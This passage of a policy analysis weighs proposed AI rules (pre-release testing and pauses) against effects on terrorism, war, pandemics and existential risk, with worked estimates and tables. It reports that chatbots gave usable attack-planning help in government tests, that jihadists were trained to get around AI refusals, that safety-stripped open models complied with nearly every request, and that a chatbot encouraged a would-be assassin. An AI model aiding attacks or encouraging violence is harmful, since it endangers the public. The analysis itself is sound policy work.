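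Screening can fail in some of the same ways as AI safeguards. An attacker will look for a company that doesn't screen orders, so one country's law is not enough if buyers can order from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. AI may also make screening harder. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past existing screening software, and worked with the software's makers to fix most of the problem. Screening also can't stop someone who already has a pathogen, as the sender of the anthrax letters did.

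The order in which governments adopt the two measures affects how much each appears to achieve. Under the earlier assumptions, the first measure removes 68% of the risk that AI adds, and the second removes another 22%. A country without compulsory screening would therefore do well to start with it. Rule A would still be worth considering afterwards, but its benefit would be about a third as large, and the case for it would depend more on vetted access keeping the burden on researchers low.

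## Estimate the effect on terrorism

Terrorists rarely use pathogens. Most use guns and bombs, and a few use drones, vehicles or chemicals. The estimate includes those attacks, along with cyberattacks on infrastructure and any violence that results from online recruitment.

### How many people terrorism kills

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025, the lowest toll in a series that starts in 2007. Only 1% of these deaths occurred outside countries with an armed conflict. Western countries had 57 deaths, almost four times as many as the year before. AI rules that affected only attacks in the West would therefore prevent few deaths in an ordinary year.

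One year's total can be misleading, though, because the worst attacks are rare. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, while the deadliest of 2023 killed more than 1,100. In the United States, the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, far more than all other terrorist attacks there since 1970 combined.

Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch (2007) found a regular pattern in the size of attacks. Above some minimum size m, the share of attacks that kill at least x people is roughly:

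(x/m)^(−1.4)

An attack at least ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. If this pattern holds from ten deaths upward, only about one attack in 630 kills at least 1,000 people, but such attacks cause 16% of the deaths. If AI helped the most ambitious attackers a little, changing the exponent from −1.4 to −1.2, the average attack would kill about 70% more people. Nearly three-quarters of that increase would come from attacks that kill at least 1,000. Years could pass without an attack that large, so the yearly statistics might show no change.

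Some of the expected harm from terrorism comes from kinds of attack that have never happened. The 2008 survey gave a 15% chance that nuclear terrorism would kill a million people by 2100. That implies at least 1,600 expected deaths a year, more than a quarter of all deaths from terrorism in 2025. The survey was informal, so this figure is a rough guide.

### What attackers have used AI for

On 1 January 2025, an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The local sheriff called this use of ChatGPT a "game-changer" and the first such case he knew of in the United States (MPR News (2025)). The explosion caused minor injuries to seven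 people and almost no damage to the hotel (Fortune (2025)). Livelsberger belonged to the Special Forces, and a search engine could have answered the questions that police described. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but nothing suggests that it made the attack possible or deadlier.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 is similar. The bomber had asked an AI chat application about explosives. But OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that his alleged accomplice had been buying an explosive ingredient since October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Investigators also described a recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The alleged accomplice died in custody, so no court tested the allegations.

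Chatbot companies could also help prevent attacks by reporting dangerous users to the police. In February 2026, an attacker carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 for violent content, but had not told the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. A duty to report such users might have helped more than another refusal by the chatbot.

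The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least 11 plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*). That number would rise even if AI gave attackers no advantage, because more people now use chatbots. To show that AI made a difference, researchers need evidence that an attack would have failed, killed fewer people or never taken place without it.

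The best evidence of this kind comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports their claims that both main factions had set up AI units and paid for subscriptions, and that foreign jihadists had trained commanders to get around the AI tools' refusals. Some said that AI advice had made their bombs more powerful. One said it had taught them to send 20 fighters on some missions instead of 200. A search engine can find a manual, but AI can also review a failed attack and suggest what to change.

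Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or claim that it enabled attacks the group couldn't have carried out otherwise. Deaths from terrorism in Nigeria rose by 46% in 2025, to 750, but outside trainers may have brought other skills too. The most recent interviews took place in mid-2025, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), so they provide little evidence about newer models or their safeguards.

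Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) are more sceptical in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, arguing that AI makes terrorists more efficient but hasn't given them new abilities, and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a device that reminded motorists when their parking would expire. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of exotic weapons, but chatbots are now cheap and simple too. The article also appeared two months before Juelich's study, which found far more extensive use than most experts had expected.

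#### What tests of chatbots can show

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. All four eventually gave useful information, each within 12 hours of testing. The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable", but acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance (MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026)).

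Anthropic asked whether the chatbots were better than an ordinary internet search. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring gains in speed was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigation therefore shows that people can get around safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much they gain by doing so.

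DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and judged 32% of the answers usable. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial for bombs and other conventional weapons like the one in biology.

### Which attacks AI could change most

Information is rarely the main obstacle to a bombing. Attackers also have to get materials without attracting attention, assemble a device that works and avoid arrest. Controls on the sale of explosive ingredients therefore work whether or not the buyer uses a chatbot, much as DNA screening does for pathogens.

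Chemical weapons are harder to make and use than bombs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, a purpose-built factory and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, far fewer than it might have. Al-Qaeda also spent heavily on chemical weapons but never developed a serious capability, according to Glazzard and colleagues. An AI model that could solve a group's practical problems might make more difference with chemical weapons than with bombs, because groups that tried to use chemical weapons have so often failed.

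Armed groups are already adopting drones without much help from chatbots. Groups in Colombia carried out 77 drone attacks in 2024 and 2025, using methods copied from the war in Ukraine. AI could help a drone find its target without a pilot, but that takes a small specialised model, so limits on the largest training runs would hardly affect it.

AI could make the biggest difference in cyberattacks, because the attacker needs no dangerous materials and an AI agent can do much of the work. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that hackers were using an open-source AI framework to automate attacks on several industries, including energy. In some cases, they gained privileged access in under three hours, according to a Bulgarian report, *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*. But the warning concerned hackers in general, and Glazzard and colleagues say that nobody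 has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite two decades of predictions.

The evidence on recruitment is weaker still. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after discussing his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The chatbot encouraged him, but nobody knows whether he would have gone without it. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate radicalisation, because it depends so much on personal relationships. Testing chatbots with single questions would miss the problem, and ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) calls for tests of longer conversations that gradually become more extreme.

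### How much time safeguards buy

A safeguard on a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, is most useful until an open-weight model with the same ability appears. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks.

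If a new ability would add B deaths a year once anyone could use it freely, and a safeguard blocks a share s of them, the safeguard prevents this many deaths over a lag of L years:

s × B × L

Assume that the ability would add 60 deaths a year, about 1% of the 2025 total, and that the safeguard blocks 70% of them.

| When the ability becomes freely available | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| After 4 months | 14 in total |
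| After 7 months | About 25 in total |
| Never | 42 every year |

If companies would provide three-quarters of this protection anyway, a law requiring it would prevent only four to six deaths for each new ability. But developers keep adding abilities, so safeguards can keep attackers a few months behind the best models while the lag lasts.

Those months help more if defenders use them well. A software company with early access to a powerful model can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar, and the fixes continue to protect people after attackers catch up. Defenders have no similar way to protect a crowded street from a bomb.

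### Whether to restrict open-weight models

Restricting open weights would make the lag longer. It would also preserve a chance to catch attackers through their chat records. Police used such records to learn what the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers had asked. When someone runs a model on a private computer, no company has a record of the chats, and none can close the account or call the police. Governments also can't safely wait for proof of harm before restricting open weights, because a release is permanent.

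Opponents of restrictions say an open model should be judged by how much danger it adds to what closed models and the internet already provide. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. Open models also let researchers study safety without a company's permission, and let a hospital or power company analyse sensitive data on its own computers. The GAO's results and Juelich's interviews also weaken the case for restrictions, because determined people got help from closed models.

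A national law might achieve little because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Suppose the best American open model is four months behind the frontier and the best Chinese one is seven months behind. An American ban would delay open access to frontier capabilities by three months and prevent about ten more deaths in the example. If the Chinese model is better, the ban would cause no delay unless China adopted it too.

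A less severe rule could require developers to test open-weight models before release and delay only those that add a serious new ability. Most open models would remain available. The rule would work best against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the delay to fix software. It would still need the cooperation of the leading developers in both countries.

### How rules could make terrorism more likely

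Police and intelligence agencies use AI to translate messages, search seized phones and find propaganda. A rule that denied them these tools could help terrorists. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025, authorities foiled 68% of plots involving only adults. If weaker intelligence reduced that to 66%, successful attacks would rise from 32 to 34 per 100 plots, or by about 6%.

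Existing laws allow a lot of such work. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but allows it under certain conditions when there is a real threat of a terrorist attack. None of the three example rules would take away existing tools. The pauses would delay better tools, though it's unclear how much those tools would help. Much of the world's terrorism takes place in Africa, but GNET (2025) found little research on how the African Union's AI strategy could guide counter-terrorism.

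The case that slower growth would increase terrorism is weaker. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) found that Hezbollah fighters who had died in action were no poorer than other Lebanese and were better educated. Alberto Abadie (2006) found that poorer countries did not face significantly more terrorism once he accounted for political freedom and other differences. Among recruits to extremist groups in sub-Saharan Africa, 71% named abuse by state forces as the turning point, while a quarter cited a lack of jobs. An AI rule that slightly slowed growth would therefore be unlikely to produce many terrorists.

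#### Violence over AI itself

People have also turned to violence because of AI. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he carried a document that warned of human extinction from AI and listed people in the industry. The same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

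A rule could reduce or increase this violence. Some people might turn away from violence if governments seemed to take the danger seriously, while others might see a moratorium as the government confirming that AI companies threaten everyone's life. ICCT also cites research suggesting that job losses from AI could create new grievances, which a slower pace might ease. Two attacks without injuries are too few to show which effect would be larger.

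### What the three example rules would do

The figures below assume the same ability, which would add 60 deaths a year once it is freely available. They exclude biological attacks and any change in the chance of a very large attack.

| Rule | Likely direction | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A, as written | Almost no effect, because it covers only biological misuse | About 0 |
| A, extended to bombs, chemicals and cyberattacks | Small decrease | 4 to 6 for each new ability |
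| B | Small decrease | Up to 60, once |
| C | Close to zero, and possibly an increase | 6 to 11, once, minus any harm from weaker defences |

Rule B, the joint pause, would prevent more deaths than the safeguards because it delays the ability itself, including in Chinese open-weight models. It would prevent the full 60 deaths only if developers in third countries don't build models with the same ability during the pause and nobody reaches it with smaller training runs.

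Under Rule C, the American pause, Chinese developers would still release an open-weight model with the new ability four to seven months after an American company would have built one. The pause would prevent only the few deaths that people would have caused by bypassing the American model's safeguards during those months. It would also deprive defenders of those months to prepare using the model. For cyberattacks, losing that preparation could easily do more harm than the pause would prevent.

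## Add up the effects and test the result

A rule can make AI safer while it prolongs other dangers, slows growth and changes the chance of war. To find out whether it does more good than harm, an analyst has to put all these effects into one sum. For a rule that delays superintelligence by T years, the total risk of existential catastrophe changes by roughly:

change in total risk ≈ −aT + (1 − r)shT + g + w + b + c

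A negative answer means the rule lowers the risk. A delay of T years lowers AI's own risk by aT, where a is the reduction per year in percentage points. It also increases exposure to other dangers by (1 − r)shT, where r is AI's own risk at launch, s is the share of the background hazard that a safe superintelligence would remove, and h is that hazard. The added exposure counts only if the launch would have gone well. If AI was going to kill everyone anyway, one more year of nuclear danger beforehand makes no difference to humanity's survival.

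The other letters are the rule's effects on existential risk through slower growth (g), war (w), pandemics (b) and terrorism (c). Strictly, an analyst should multiply these effects by 1 − r too, for the same reason. The sum omits this factor for simplicity, so when r is 50% it can make a side effect look twice as large as it is.

### Put each effect in one place

Several effects could go under more than one letter. The table gives one way to divide them.

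| Term | What belongs in it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| aT | Extra safety research, minus any harm from a sudden leap when training resumes | Safety work that companies would have done anyway |
| (1 − r)shT | Wars, outbreaks and other disasters that superintelligence would have prevented | Dangers that the rule itself creates |
| g | Conflict that starts because people are poorer | The longer time that slow growth keeps people in danger |
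| w | Wars that the rule provokes or prevents in other ways | Wars that a recession causes |
| b | Attacks that the rule blocks, and research that its safeguards obstruct | Vaccines that arrive late only because AI does |
| c | Attacks with bombs, chemicals or computers | Attacks with pathogens |

Deaths from late vaccines are the easiest to count twice. The exposure term already includes the 50,000 deaths that a one-year delay might cause, because they are among the 250,000 a year that pandemics like Covid would cause on average.

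McAleese points out that war could make countries more reckless with new technology, which could also raise the risk from AI itself. That harm can be counted either in w or as a reduction in a, but not both. Here it is counted in w.

### The three rules compared

The most important inputs are McAleese's guesses from 2022 of a 50% risk at launch and one percentage point of progress a year. He chose 50% because it lies between Ord's estimate of 10% and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible without any alignment work. He expected progress to slow once the easiest discoveries had been made, but also to speed up as the field grew and its work became more relevant. He assumed these trends would roughly cancel out.

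Ord's estimates for every risk except AI combine to about 8.7% a century, so h is about 0.087 percentage points a year. This is slightly more than the 0.08 used earlier because it includes nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters.

In the table, "sourced" means somebody published the figure, even if it was a guess. All effects are in percentage points of existential risk.

| Input or effect | Rule A: testing | Rule B: joint pause | Rule C: American pause | Basis |
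|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, T | 1 month | 12 months | 9 months | Assumed |
| Safety gained per year, a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Sourced for B, assumed for A and C |
| AI's own risk at launch, r | 50% | 50% | 50% | Sourced |
| Background hazard, h | 0.087 a year | 0.087 a year | 0.087 a year | Sourced |
| Share removed, s | 100% | 100% | 100% | Assumed |
| Safety gained, −aT | 0 | −1 | −0.375 | Calculated |
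| Added exposure, (1 − r)shT | +0.004 | +0.044 | +0.033 | Calculated |
| Growth, g | About 0 | Up to +0.001 | Up to +0.001 | Assumed |
| War, w | About 0 | −0.012 to +0.002 | −0.005 to +0.005 | Assumed |
| Pandemics, b | −0.015 over five years | −0.014 | −0.010 | Assumed, scaled from sourced forecasts |
| Terrorism, c | 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Assumed |
| Total | −0.01 | −0.98 to −0.97 | −0.36 to −0.35 | Calculated |

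The growth and war figures assume that one great-power war in 100 ends in existential catastrophe. The pandemic figure for Rule B assumes that the postponed models would have raised the yearly chance of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 0.5%. Avoiding that increase cuts that year's risk by 40%, and the table applies the same reduction to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics.

Rule B has by far the best total, but almost all of it comes from one guess about safety research. Rule A adds and removes much less risk. Its safeguards remove about 0.003 points a year, so they take about 15 months to offset the exposure added by its delay, or about two and a half years if the analyst also multiplies b by 1 − r. With the superforecasters' figures, they would take more than 60 years. A government could adopt Rule A and a pause together, so it doesn't have to choose between the two rules.

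Rule C has half of Rule B's yearly safety gain because Chinese developers might not use the extra time for safety. Its total would fall to zero if letting them catch up raised AI's own risk at launch by about a third of a percentage point, for example because a less careful developer launched first. Rule C's delay may also be longer than nine months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that learns partly from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy, so a country that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests.

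### How much extra war would cancel the benefit

Ignoring side effects, Rule B changes existential risk by −1 + 0.5 × 0.087, or about −0.96 points. An increase in the chance of war would cancel this reduction if the increase, multiplied by the chance that such a war ends in existential catastrophe, equaled 0.96 points. If a is only 0.05, the pause changes the risk by −0.05 + 0.0435, or −0.0065 points, so a much smaller increase in the chance of war would cancel the reduction.

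| Chance that the war ends in existential catastrophe | Extra war risk that cancels the benefit if a = 1 | Extra war risk that cancels it if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than 100 points, so impossible | 6.5 points |
| 1% | 96 points | 0.65 points |
| 10% | 9.6 points | 0.065 points |
| 50% | 1.9 points | 0.013 points |

All the chances in the first column are assumptions, and McAleese gives no figure for them. Dividing Ord's yearly estimate for nuclear war by the rate of past great-power wars gives between 0.04% and 0.08%, which is close to the top row. However, that leaves out war's indirect effect on the risk from AI. If a war raised that risk from 50% to 60%, the 10% row would fit better.

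In the earlier example, accusations of cheating added half a percentage point to the risk of war. If a is 1, this increase is far too small to matter in any row. If a is 0.05, the increase cancels the benefit when more than about 1.3% of such wars end in existential catastrophe.

The risk of a dispute may also grow during the pause. In Gan's model, a secret programme can reach the frozen frontier sooner as computing power grows, which leaves the other side less time to respond. If a country's computing power doubles every six months, a secret run that would take 12 months if begun at the start of the pause would take only three if begun a year later. Gan finds that an agreement can last only if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

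### Count expected deaths instead

The next table repeats the sum, measured in expected deaths and leaving out side effects. It assumes that an existential catastrophe kills all 8 billion people. It shows ordinary deaths separately because hardly any of them result from war, pandemics or terrorism.

| Change in expected deaths, in millions | Rule B, a = 1 | Rule B, a = 0.05 | Rule C, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
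| AI's own risk | −80 | −4 | −30 |
| Other existential risks | +3.5 | +3.5 | +2.6 |
| Smaller nuclear wars and pandemics | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total for disasters | −76 | −0.4 | −27 |
| Ordinary deaths that superintelligence would have prevented | +31 | +31 | +23 |
| Total including ordinary deaths | −45 | +31 | −4 |

Side effects would barely change the totals for Rule B if a is 1, but they could outweigh the total for disasters if a is 0.05. On the earlier figures, the rule would save about 1.1 million expected lives by preventing biological attacks, and its effect on war could range from about 1 million fewer expected deaths to 0.2 million more.

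If we count ordinary deaths, Rule B has to lower AI's own risk by about 0.43 points to break even, ten times the earlier threshold. That is probably too strict, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it launches. A more realistic assumption would put the threshold between 0.04 and 0.43 points.

The size of a war matters more under this measure. When a is 0.05, Rule B saves 0.4 million lives before side effects. If each nuclear war killed 10 million people, the risk of a great-power war would have to rise by about 25 percentage points to cancel that benefit. If each killed a billion, a rise of a quarter of a point would be enough.

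Rule A looks better when judged by expected deaths than by its effect on existential risk, if the attacks it prevents would have been large. If the average epidemic would have killed a million people and vetted researchers kept their access, the rule would prevent 500 deaths a year and cause 125, a net reduction of 375. It would then take 11 years to make up for the 4,200 deaths that its one-month delay might cause. If the average were 5 million, the rule would prevent 2,500 deaths a year and still cause 125, so it would make up for the delay in about 1.8 years.

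### Which inputs reverse the verdict

An analyst can find out which inputs matter by changing one at a time until the total reaches zero. The next table shows this test for Rule B, using existential risk and leaving out side effects.

| Input | Value used | Pause does harm if a = 1 and | Pause does harm if a = 0.05 and |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background hazard, h | 0.087 points a year | h is above 2 points | h is above 0.1 points |
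| AI's own risk at launch, r | 50% | No value of r is enough | r is below 42.5% |
| Share removed, s | 100% | No value of s is enough | No value of s is enough |
| Length, T | 1 year | No length is enough | No length is enough |

With the other inputs unchanged, the pause does harm if a is below 0.044 points, less than a twentieth of McAleese's guess. A better estimate of a would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of nuclear risk. Changing one input at a time can mislead, though, because several inputs may be somewhat wrong at once. The test also treats a as constant, but a pause can't remove more risk than AI poses. If r were only 5%, a pause could reduce it by one point a year for at most five years.

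Another test is to replace all the figures with someone else's. The table treats each source's estimate of AI risk as the risk at launch. For the tournament groups, it subtracts the AI estimate from the total to get a rough background hazard.

| Whose figures | r | h per year | Yearly fall in AI's own risk needed to break even | The same, as a share of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese for AI, Ord for the rest | 50% | 0.087 points | 0.044 points | 0.09% |
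| Ord for both | 10% | 0.087 points | 0.078 points | 0.8% |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 0.038 points | 0.037 points | 1.2% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.008 points | 0.008 points | 2.1% |

The safer someone thinks AI is, the larger the share of its risk that research must remove before they should support a pause. Even so, if the side effects were small, research that removed 3% of AI's own risk each year would be enough in every row.

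### Use ranges, and allow for inputs that move together

Published guesses about safety research vary much more than estimates of the background hazard. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a fall of 35 points. If companies also move the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, the chance falls to 15%. The gap between these results and McAleese's guess of one point shows that a single estimate tells us little, but it doesn't show that the guess is too low, because the results come from one set of assumptions about a short and very dangerous period.

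Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a lies between 0.01 and 10 points, and assumes its values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle estimate is then about 0.3 points, and the pause has about a one-in-six chance of doing harm before counting side effects. The average benefit is about 2.8 points, nine times the middle estimate, because a few very high values pull it up. The analyst should publish all three numbers.

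Inputs can also be high or low together because they share a cause. If relations between the United States and China are bad, a pause is more likely to start a war, and a war is more likely to go nuclear. Suppose relations are equally likely to be calm or tense. If they are calm, the pause adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of war, and 0.1% of such wars end in existential catastrophe. If they are tense, it adds 5 points, and 10% of such wars end in existential catastrophe. The correct method is to multiply the inputs within each case and then average the results, which gives 0.25 points of existential risk. Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives 0.13 points, about half as much.

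The same bad relations could encourage cheating, which would reduce the safety gained. An analyst should therefore describe a few complete situations and choose the inputs for each, instead of choosing every input separately. Combining the worst value of every input without checking whether those values could occur together would make almost any rule look dangerous.

### When more information is worth having

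Better information is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose a is equally likely to be 1 or 0.05, and side effects are negligible. Measured by existential risk, Rule B is worth adopting either way, so learning the true value wouldn't change the decision. If ordinary deaths count, the rule saves 45 million lives in one case and costs 31 million in the other. On average it saves about 7.5 million, so a government that didn't know the true value would adopt it. A government that did know would adopt the rule only if it saved lives, and would save about 23 million on average. Learning the true value would therefore save about 15 million more lives on average.

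Safety tests could provide some evidence of how risky a new AI system is. In Bostrom's example, a new system's chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be one of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Its chance of failing a test equals that risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If we ignore any safety work done in the meantime, passing one test lowers the average to about 20%, and failing one raises it to about 80%. These tests are good at detecting terrible systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

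Governments could also learn from the pauses that companies have already taken. Independent researchers could examine which faults safety teams found during those weeks and whether fixing them made later models behave better. This would not measure a directly, but it might show whether a pause produces useful work.

### Choose a rule that does tolerably under every plausible view

If nobody can agree on probabilities, a government can compare how badly each option might turn out. In one method, called minimax regret, the government calculates how far each option falls short of the best result available in each situation. It then chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or "regret", is smallest.

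The table uses invented situations in which the reviewed pause ends after three months if research is achieving nothing and one war in ten ends in existential catastrophe.

| Situation | No pause | One-year pause | Pause with a review after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research works (a = 1) and there is no dispute | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Research achieves nothing and there is no dispute | 0 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
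| Research achieves nothing and a full-year pause would add 5 points of war risk | 0 | +0.54 | +0.14 |
| Largest regret | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The reviewed pause is best if the reviewers judge correctly. If they mistakenly ended a productive pause after three months, its largest regret would rise to 0.72, higher than that of the fixed pause. The result also depends on which situations people consider plausible. If 30% of wars ended in existential catastrophe, a full-year pause would have a larger regret than no pause.

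*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret to choose how companies should divide their computing power. Among the rules the paper tests, fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little. It loses more when safety work also makes AI more capable, because a regulator who learned that in advance could choose quite different shares.

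There is also an argument for limiting the speed of development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns about a technology's dangers, or how much of the harm the company takes into account. The company can learn by expanding the technology or by waiting. Expansion is irreversible, so going slowly keeps the option of stopping if evidence of danger appears.

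Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case protection by capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. This adjustable cap is also the only rule with that protection that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. The proof covers one company with no foreign rival, so it supports Rule B more than Rule C.

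A government could also cap the risk instead of fixing the length of a pause. This would set a limit on the remaining risk, which a fixed pause doesn't do, but the delay would grow if research went slowly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a well-run risk cap would be ideal, because companies could advance when they had strong evidence of safety. But it warns that risk assessments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this rule than with a simpler one.

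### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Critics can reasonably question the value of adding up guesses. A result such as −0.96 looks like a measurement, but almost all of it comes from one person's estimate of research progress. Someone who wants a particular verdict can easily choose inputs that produce it. The sum may also leave out the most important effect. McAleese uses Bostrom's term "crucial considerations" for arguments that can reverse a conclusion once someone notices them.

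The usual reply is that people who refuse to do the sum are still guessing. A minister who rejects a pause because it might provoke a war has judged that the danger of war outweighs the safety gained. Writing the judgement down lets other people see which part they disagree with. Rough inputs are also enough to settle some disputes. If a is 1, for example, the pause would reduce risk even if Ord's estimate of the background hazard were 20 times too low.

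This reply is convincing only when the result is larger than the likely errors. If a is 0.05, the margin is 0.0065 points, and no one can estimate any of the side effects that accurately. The effect on existential risk would then be unknown, and the decision would have to depend on other things, such as cost or public consent.

McAleese's answer to such uncertainty is to look for "robustly positive" actions, which are very likely to help in many situations. These include safety research, work on other existential risks and efforts to keep the peace. Even these require some judgement. For instance, he thinks safety research is unlikely to backfire, but that would be less certain if much of it also sped up AI.

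### Revise a rule that fails

When a rule fails the test, adding up its effects shows which part to change. Shortening a harmful pause may not be enough to make it beneficial. The safety gained and the added exposure both grow in proportion to the pause's length, so if a year-long pause does net harm, a month-long one does too, though less. Some dangers, such as a dispute over the first inspections, may be just as large under a short pause.

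A better change may be to specify what companies do with the idle chips, which Rule B doesn't cover. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if companies give all their computing power to customers during a pause, but at more than twice its usual speed if they move the power freed from capability research into safety. If *a* were 0.05 at the usual speed, giving all the power to customers would reduce it to 0.025, and the pause would do harm. Moving the freed power into safety would raise *a* to about 0.11, more than twice the break-even level.

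Governments could also get more safety research without a pause. Gan considers a rule that shifts computing power from customers to this research, mostly in the early months, so that more capable models still arrive on their original dates. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the final period of development. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The rule adds no exposure to other dangers because T is zero. But these results rely on the same kind of unmeasured assumptions as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which Gan also wrote, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

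It would also be harder to enforce. Cloud companies can see whether their chips are training a model or serving customers, but it is much harder to tell whether researchers are making a model safer or more capable. More intrusive inspections could cause more disputes between the United States and China, so an analyst would have to re-estimate w after the change.

A narrower rule may avoid some of these problems. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes restrictions that apply only when automated AI research passes a danger threshold. This would give companies a reason to move resources from the dangerous work into safety or wider use of existing AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* questions whether slowing AI does more good than harm, and therefore recommends restricting only work that could cause serious and irreversible damage.

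Rule C needs a different change because its main weakness is that China keeps training. The AI Futures Project recommends replacing national limits with international ones as early as possible. Rule A would improve if developers tested each model while doing other necessary work, because the testing would then cause no delay.

### Signs of a bad assessment

Some faults are visible without checking the calculations.

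- It compares the rule with a world in which companies and governments do nothing else about AI.
- It compares a chance of extinction with a chance of 10 million deaths, or a yearly risk with a risk over a century.
- It gives a published guess the same weight as a measurement because both have a source.
- It assumes that a pause makes AI safer without explaining who will do the research and with what computing power.
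- It lists many ways in which the rule could cause a war and none in which it could prevent one, or the reverse.
- It uses one expected value for a danger that might kill either nobody or billions of people.
- It reports a total to three decimal places but doesn't say how wrong the main input would have to be to change the verdict.
- It switches from existential risk to expected deaths, or back, when the first measure gives an unwelcome answer.
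- It treats the rule as permanent when counting the costs and temporary when counting the benefits.
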